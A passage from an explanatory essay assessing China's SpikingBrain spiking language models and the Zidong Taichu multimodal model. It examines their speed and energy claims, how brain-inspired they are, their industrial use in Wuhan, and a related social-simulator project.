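The headline speed figure for SpikingBrain-7B compares how long models take to read a text and produce the first token of an answer. With a text of 1 million tokens spread over 32 chips, SpikingBrain-7B took 1.05 seconds and Qwen2.5-7B took 27.9 seconds, which is 26.5 times as long. Xinhua reported this number alongside the statement that the model ran entirely on Chinese chips, but the team measured it on Nvidia H100s.

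The team reports that SpikingBrain is more than 100 times faster than Qwen at 4 million tokens. They timed SpikingBrain at 1.07 seconds on 128 chips, but extrapolated Qwen's time because they lacked the resources to run it at that length. The estimate is plausible. Quadrupling the length of the text means 16 times the attention work, which would take about four times as long on four times as many chips. That gives 112 seconds for Qwen, or 104 times SpikingBrain's time. However, the two models used different methods to pass data between chips, so some of the gap may come from those methods rather than the models themselves.

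To separate the effects of the new attention, the experts and the pulses, Pan and colleagues converted a smaller Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters, several times using different combinations of the three. Given a text of 128,000 tokens, the original model took 12.6 seconds to produce its first token. The new attention alone cut this to 4.7 seconds, and the experts alone raised it to 14.2. The pulses made no difference, because a GPU handles them as ordinary whole numbers. The researchers call the attention design the dominant source of the speed.

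That design didn't come from neuroscience. Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed linear attention in 2020 to make transformers faster, and Mistral 7B used a sliding window in 2023. Alibaba and Moonshot also mix linear with full attention, in Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, without claiming to imitate the brain. On a single MetaX chip, SpikingBrain-7B took 12.0 seconds to read a text of 128,000 tokens and write a short answer, while Mistral took 11.9 and Qwen took 45.1. In another software package, SpikingBrain took 16.0 seconds and Mistral took 28.4.

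The faster attention mixture lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 61.8 to 56.1 in the experiment, while a version with only a 4,000-token window scored 61.7. Full attention found a fact hidden in a text of 8,000 tokens 98.4% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the window-only version and 44.4% for the mixture.

Linear attention's one clear strength here was fitting more into a small memory, as intended. With a memory equivalent to 64 tokens, it found the hidden fact 39.4% of the time, while a window of 128 tokens never did. It was still less reliable than a model that keeps everything.

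Pan and colleagues reply that more and better training data can reduce this weakness, and point to industrial models that mix linear and full attention and retrieve facts about as well as transformers. That is a good defence of linear attention, but it doesn't help the case for brain-inspired design, which those models didn't use.

### SpikingBrain 2.0

In April 2026 the team released a successor, described in *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). Xu and Li were again the corresponding authors. The team converted a newer Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B, into a 5-billion-parameter language model, and made a second version that also handles images. This time they trained on Nvidia A100s.

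The main change was a better memory for long texts. Nine of the 36 layers now divide the text into blocks, estimate which blocks matter for the current token, and apply exact attention only to those. In 26 other layers, linear attention splits its running memory into compartments and updates only a few at a time, so different pieces of information interfere less. The last layer keeps full attention.

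The team chose the type of attention for each layer by replacing the attention in one layer at a time and measuring how much the scores fell. It used exact attention in the layers where the replacement lowered scores most. This is sensible engineering, but it's hard to see any neuroscience in it.

Converting the language model also took only 14 billion tokens of further training before its instruction tuning, down from about 150 billion. The team found that they no longer needed most of the earlier data once they used better data, chose layers carefully and trained the new model to imitate the old one.

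On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, the new model scored 50.9 at 32,000 tokens, up from 17.2 for SpikingBrain-7B but below the 85.6 of the Qwen model that the team converted. Pan and colleagues say their model recovers more than 95% of Qwen3-4B's average performance. This is true against the base version of Qwen3-4B, but the figure is about 89% against the instruction-tuned version they started from. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a version trained for reasoning solved 33% of the problems, or 47% after extra training, while Qwen's reasoning version solved 77%.

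At 4 million tokens, the new model was 10.1 times as fast as the comparison model, and this time the team measured both. The gain is smaller than the 100-fold estimate for the first version partly because the new design uses more exact attention, though the comparison model and the number of chips also changed. With eight A100s, the new model processed a text of 10 million tokens in about an hour and fifty minutes, while Qwen ran out of memory at 4 million.

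### The energy savings

Energy was the heart of Xu and Poo's case, and here the evidence is thinnest. Pan and colleagues calculated the saving for the first version from published figures for the energy of single operations on an older type of chip. Multiplying and adding two 16-bit numbers takes 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and 8-bit whole numbers need 0.23. An 8-bit addition takes about 0.03. An activation produces 1.13 pulses on average and each pulse triggers one addition, so the cost is

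1.13 × 0.03 = 0.034 picojoules

That is about 43 times less than the 16-bit operation. But a factor of 6.5 comes from switching to 8-bit numbers, which conventional models often do too. The pulses account for the remaining factor of 6.8.

The calculation covers only arithmetic, but moving data between memory and processor often takes more energy. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and call their assumptions idealised. Memory chips deliver data in blocks, so a silent neuron doesn't reduce data movement if its weights share a block with those of an active one. The circuits that detect and route pulses also use energy, and the number of pulses varies with the text.

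The reported 69.15% sparsity is the share of available time slots that contain no pulse, not the share of neurons that are silent. Only 18.4% of the neurons send no pulse at all, and the rest still need their weights.

For SpikingBrain 2.0, the team also designed a circuit for the pulses. In a detailed simulation, it drew 317 milliwatts, compared with 593 for a conventional 8-bit circuit, and took up 71% less area. The 47% power saving is useful, but it amounts to a reduction by a factor of 1.9 rather than 6.8.

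Even that may be too generous, because energy use also depends on running time. The new circuit receives its pulses one after another, up to seven for each activation. If it takes more than 1.9 times as long as the conventional circuit to do the same job, it uses more energy. Pan and colleagues give the power and area of the two circuits but not their running times.

Neither paper reports running SpikingBrain on a neuromorphic chip. CASIA scientists and Swiss partners have developed a neuromorphic sensing chip, Speck, which draws 0.42 milliwatts at rest according to Xinhua. But a small sensor chip is very different from one that can hold billions of weights, and neuromorphic hardware is not yet widely available, according to the 2.0 paper. A convincing test would run the same model with and without pulses, each version on the hardware that suits it best, and compare the electricity used per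 answer.

### How brain-inspired is it?

Both models learned by backpropagation, the method that Xu and Poo had proposed to improve or replace. Converting activations to pulse counts makes backpropagation harder because it involves rounding. With a threshold of 0.2, activations of 1.00 and 1.02 both round to 5 pulses, so the small change doesn't affect the output and backpropagation gets no signal for adjusting the model. The team used the straight-through estimator, a standard technique that ignores the rounding when computing the corrections. SpikingBrain therefore provides no evidence for or against brain-like learning rules.

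A sceptic could argue that the pulses are just quantisation, the common practice of rounding a model's numbers to save memory and energy. Pan and colleagues more or less agree on the mathematics. They call the pulse coding one of two "quantization paths" and describe whole-number activations and pulse sequences as equivalent. They argue that this equivalence is useful because engineers can train a model on GPUs now and move it to pulse-driven chips later. The value of the brain-like part therefore depends on how good those chips turn out to be.

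Li defended the label in an interview with the Chinese newspaper Global Times (陈, *首款类脑脉冲大模型“瞬悉1.0”团队科学家接受《环球时报》专访*). Li said that the brain guides the design, that pulses can save power on suitable chips, and that the model compresses what it has read, as people do, instead of keeping every word. The comparison with human memory is a fair analogy, but engineers had already found the same compression by rearranging a formula. The team also didn't use the atlases of brain cells and connections that Xu and Poo had recommended as a source of designs.

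The label "non-Transformer" is also overstated. SpikingBrain-7B uses different attention, but the rest of its network and most of its weights come from a transformer. The 76-billion-parameter model and SpikingBrain 2.0 both keep some full attention.

Large language models that use pulses also predate SpikingBrain. In *SpikeLLM* (2025), Xing, Gao and colleagues, including Li, had already redesigned models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to use them. SpikingBrain is new in combining pulses with attention that needs less computation and with Chinese training hardware.

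### A note on misuse

The first SpikingBrain paper also briefly discusses the risks of cheap AI, which Xu and Poo left out in 2023. Pan and colleagues, including Xu, write that wider access could increase the amount of harmful, biased or unsafe content. They advise users to add safety guardrails and local moderation filters, especially on small devices.

This is sensible but weak, because someone who wants to misuse an open model can leave the filters out. The team published the code for both versions online, and neither paper reports testing how easily the models produce harmful content.

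## Zidong Taichu and its use in Wuhan

SpikingBrain is still mostly a research project, but companies already use Zidong Taichu in factories and warehouses. CASIA began work on it in 2019 with separate models for speech, text and images. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 convinced the CASIA researcher Wang Jinqiao that using one model for many tasks could lead to AGI, because GPT-3 could translate, parse sentences and pick out names.

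According to *更懂世界杯！海淀全栈国产AI* (2026), a company profile from a business federation in Beijing's Haidian district, Xu led the successful bid to make the model a project under the academy's five-year plan for 2021–25. This early work is his clearest contribution to the model. The profile calls him "then director" (时任所长), which suggests that he had left the post by June 2026, although the phrase can mean only that he held it at the time of the bid.

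### From version 1.0 to 5.0

| Version | Date | Stated size | Main kinds of data or new abilities | Hardware and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | July 2021 | about 100 billion parameters | text, images, sound | Huawei Ascend 910A chips, MindSpore |
| 2.0 | June 2023 | no new figure | adds video, sensor signals and 3D point clouds | Huawei Ascend chips, MindSpore |
| 3.0 | November 2024 | about 100 billion | reasoning across kinds of data | runs at the Wuhan AI Computing Center |
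| 4.0 | by October 2025 | not stated | reasoning with images, videos up to three hours long | "fully domestic", chip not stated |
| 5.0-9B | September 2026 | about 9 billion | text, images, video | not stated |

The first version was hard to train. Wang says in the Haidian profile that chips overheated and dropped out, storage networks failed and few programmers knew Huawei's MindSpore. The team saved the model every two hours so that a crash would erase at most two hours of training. The team probably used the Ascend 910A mainly because of the bid's promise to use only Chinese technology. Wang says it was the only option because supplies of Nvidia's A100 to China were restricted, but American export controls on the A100 came in 2022, a year after the release.

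Wang described version 2.0 at a Huawei summit in May 2023, a month before Xu launched it. At the same summit, according to MindSpore's *From Perception to Cognition*, CASIA opened up a version of the text, image and speech model with 3.8 billion parameters, a small fraction of the advertised 100 billion. At the launch, Xu had the new model tell Beethoven's story from the *Moonlight Sonata* and find positions in a 3D scene, as MindSpore reported. (A point cloud is a set of measured points that traces the shape of an object or room.)

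Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) note in *Wuhan's AI Development* that the 100-billion figure for version 3.0 is the developers' own. The model won a technology award at the 2024 World Internet Conference, according to China Daily's *Zidong Taichu multimodal model 3.0 launched at OVC*. Version 4.0 can enlarge, rotate or shift an image while working on a question. In a demonstration for Hubei Daily (2025), it estimated from a picture of a snooker table how many more shots a player needed to win.

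科学网 reports that the developers built the newest version, ZDTaichu5.0-9B, on Qwen3.5-9B, an Alibaba language model, and C-RADIOv4-H, a vision model. C-RADIO comes from Nvidia, an American company, although the makers have always advertised Zidong Taichu as Chinese from the chips upwards. The new version's listed inputs also leave out sound, one of the three original kinds of data. Using ready-made parts is a sensible way to build a good small model, and the SpikingBrain team did the same with Qwen, but much of what version 5.0-9B can do comes from Alibaba and Nvidia.

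### How the model joins text, images and sound

*OPT* (2021), a CASIA paper that appeared in the month of the release, is the best public guide to the first version's design. Its authors include Wang but not Xu. The paper describes a model for the same three kinds of data, but this model must be smaller than the full 100-billion-parameter one. The researchers trained it on four V100 chips from the American company Nvidia. The chips hold at most 32 gigabytes each, or 128 in total, while 100 billion parameters would take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each.

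The model has three parts:

- **Single-modal encoders.** One turns pieces of words into vectors, one does the same for regions of an image, and one for short stretches of sound.
- **A cross-modal encoder.** This transformer takes all the vectors together, so that attention can link a word to a part of the picture or a moment in the recording.
- **Decoders.** One writes text. The other produces a series of codes, which a further network turns into an image.

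In the first training task, the researchers hide some pieces of the input and the model has to fill them in. For example, the input might be a photograph of a dog with a red ball, together with the sentence "the dog carries a red ball" as text and as speech. If the researchers hide the word "red" in the text, the remaining text could just as well describe a blue ball, but the model can get the missing word from the picture and the recording.

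Suppose the attention scores for the hidden word are 3 for the image region with the ball, 2 for the spoken "red" and 0 for the sky. The exponentials of these scores add up as follows:

e³ + e² + e⁰ = 20.1 + 7.4 + 1 = 28.5

The ball then gets 70% of the weight, the spoken word 26% and the sky 4%. If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.5, its error is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. At 0.9, the error would be 0.11. With many such examples, the model learns which sounds, words and shapes go together.

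The second task teaches the model to caption and create images by removing one kind of data entirely. The text decoder generates a missing sentence from the photograph and the recording, and the image decoder generates a missing photograph from the words.

In the third task, the researchers swap parts between examples. If they replace the picture of the dog with one of a kitchen, the text and speech still match each other but not the image. The model has to classify whether all three match, only a particular pair matches, or none do. This trains it to detect whether a whole picture fits a whole description, which is useful for search.

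The training examples came from Open Images, a Google collection of photographs. Examples with all three kinds of data are much rarer than plain text, which limits what the method can achieve without other sources. The paper reports promising results in understanding and generation, but these come from the researchers' own tests of a small model in 2021 and are weak evidence of how later versions perform.

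### Have outsiders tested it?

No independent test of versions 2.0 to 5.0 is known. 第一财经's *紫东太初开源ZDTaichu5.0‑9B* (2026) reports the company's claim that 5.0-9B came first among models of up to 10 billion parameters on eight of nine tests of spatial understanding. That size limit excludes the strongest models. The tests cover skills such as recognising a scene from another angle, which a robot needs.

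*Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, ranked models on questions that combine pictures and text. GPT-5 came first with 91%, and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro was the best Chinese model with 85%. Zidong Taichu was not among the top 18. The full report covers more than 30 Chinese and American models up to August 2025, which was too early to include Zidong Taichu 5.0. The company has published that version's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can now check the claims.

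### Wuhan AI Research and its customers

Wuhan AI Research opened in December 2021 under CASIA's leadership, with plans for a staff of 200. Wang directs it, and is also CASIA's deputy chief engineer and chair of the company that sells Zidong Taichu. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Researcher on Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a division of labour in which a CASIA centre does the theory, Wuhan AI Research does the engineering and the company makes the products. Xu has no documented post at Wuhan AI Research. Xu ran its parent institute and promoted the model, but the credit for the model's industrial work belongs to Wang's teams and their partners.

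The most detailed results come from Hubei Daily, which got them from the developers and their partners.

With the laser company HGTech and the carmaker Dongfeng, the team automated the planning of welds. Workers used to reprogram the robots whenever a production line switched to a new product. The model instead measures the gap between two pieces of metal and how far their edges are out of line, then calculates a path within milliseconds. It handles 25 welding processes and reportedly brings in more than 10 million yuan a year. Welding a whole vehicle takes 43 seconds, but Hubei Daily gives no earlier time for comparison. Factories have long used sensors that follow a seam, so it is fairer to compare the model with those systems than with manual reprogramming.

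**Medical supplies.** The distributor Jointown uses the model to identify tens of thousands of orthopaedic devices and consumables. A stock check that took three days now takes four hours, which is 18 times as fast if the old check ran day and night, or 6 times as fast if staff worked eight-hour days. Even a sixfold gain would be very useful to a warehouse. The newspaper also reports a 30-fold gain in identification efficiency, which must be a narrower measure.

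A specialised model that inspects chips for defects reportedly raised the yield, the share of chips that work, by 4%. If the yield was 90% before, it could have risen to 94% or to 93.6%, depending on whether the 4% means percentage points or a relative increase. It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the model rather than from other changes in the factory.

At the 2023 launch, Xu named medical uses including a neurosurgery robot that combines visual and tactile data and help with diagnosing rare diseases at a Beijing hospital. These uses would be harder and more valuable than counting stock, but Xu gave no results for patients.

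### What the computing centre's figures measure

The Wuhan AI Computing Center, which supplied computing power for Zidong Taichu, opened in May 2021 with a capacity of 100 petaflops. One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. Huawei rated its Ascend 910 chip at 256 trillion calculations per second at launch, so 100 petaflops is equivalent to about 390 of these chips. By September 2024 the centre had 400 petaflops, a little over 1% of the 30,000 petaflops that planners expected all of Wuhan to have in 2025.

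The centre had signed up 270 users by March 2023. In September 2024 it reportedly served 300 companies and had helped develop more than 200 AI "solutions". If "users" and "companies" mean roughly the same thing, their number grew by only about 11% in those 18 months.

The later figures are for the model rather than the centre. In November 2025 Hubei Daily reported more than 1,000 partner companies but only 60 applications, or about 17 companies for each, so many of the partnerships must be loose or share a product. The company's general manager expected revenue of around 100 million yuan for 2025, which is small for a business with 1,000 active customers.

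All of these measure adoption. A company counts as a user whether it runs its main production line on the model or tried it once, and a "solution" counts whether or not it saves money. To show a gain in productivity, researchers would have to compare output per worker or defect rates in factories that adopted the model with those in similar factories that did not. At a Wuhan event in November 2026, reported in 第一财经's *破局AI落地困境* (2026), Yang Qiang of Hong Kong Polytechnic University said that many AI pilots work as demonstrations and then stall because the company can't calculate what they save. The event launched a new AI platform for local companies, built on Alibaba's Qwen.

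Customer numbers are even weaker evidence of progress towards AGI, because a thousand factories could use a model that only inspects welds. Progress would appear as transfer between tasks, for example if training on welding data also made the model better at sorting medical supplies.

### Is Wuhan a test bed for AGI?

Hannas, Chang and Chou see the work in Wuhan as much more than industrial modernisation. In their reading, AI there learns from real activity in factories, shops and daily life, under values set by the Communist Party. They say it improves as it works, moves towards AGI and then spreads to the rest of China. They treat CASIA's programme and a "social simulator" from a Peking University institute as two parts of one project.

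Part of this is well supported. Wang writes in Hubei Daily that factories supply images, sensor readings and machine logs, and that feedback from use drives the next round of development. The team is also setting up five robot training centres, in Wuhan, Foshan, Qingdao, Zhenjiang and Jilin province, with about 100 robot companies as partners. MindSpore's account of the 2023 launch gives "self-evolving general AI" as a goal.

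But Wang describes ordinary product development, in which engineers collect data, adapt the base model to an industry and install the result. Wang does not describe the model updating itself as it works. Version 5.0-9B also fits the theory badly, because it would be strange to start again from Alibaba's and Nvidia's models if Zidong Taichu were growing towards AGI through its experience in Wuhan. The team may have carried its factory data over, but neither announcement of the new version mentions this.

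Hannas and colleagues' translation also makes the 2021 plan sound more ambitious. They translate its aim, 自主可控通用人工智能, as "autonomously controllable AGI". In Chinese technology policy, 自主可控 usually means that China controls the technology and doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. 通用人工智能 can mean general-purpose AI, so "general-purpose AI under Chinese control" is at least as good a translation, and it fits the plan's immediate aim of bringing AI into local industry, science and commerce.

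The report's evidence on values comes mainly from the work of Zhu Songchun, who rejects the idea that larger language models alone can produce AGI. In Zhu's design, values are built-in standards that give an AI reasons to explore and act. The report cites no evidence that Zidong Taichu works this way. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", but this requirement limits what a model may produce and applies to chatbots nationwide.

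### The separate social simulator

The simulator belongs to the PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Peking University set up in November 2022. Zhu is the institute's chief scientist and Wu Zhiqiang is its executive director. The institute is in the same development zone as Wuhan AI Research but has different leaders and a different purpose. The simulator fills a 3D model of a city with simulated people who have needs and values and respond to one another. Officials could test a policy on these simulated people before applying it to real ones. Zhu announced version 1.0 in October 2024 and suggested uses such as monitoring population flows and giving early warning of social problems.

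These uses are a good reason to worry about surveillance, especially if the simulator uses data about real individuals. The report says the developers are "deploying" it in Wuhan, but the report's sources are mostly announcements and descriptions of what the system will do. They don't identify a city department that has based a decision on the simulator.

Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. The report says that a 2025 funding guide from China's National Natural Science Foundation confirms state backing for the simulator, but the passage it quotes calls for research on realistic simulations with many agents and doesn't name the Wuhan system. The report also presents AgentSociety, a Tsinghua University project, as continued development of the simulator. According to its paper's title, AgentSociety runs on large language models, and the Wuhan simulator is supposed to be an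 alternative to that technology.

The main evidence for the link to CASIA is a forum that the PKU-Wuhan institute hosted in October 2024, where, according to the report, the two efforts came together. The report cites no shared data, staff or software. There is also no evidence that Xu was involved in the simulator.
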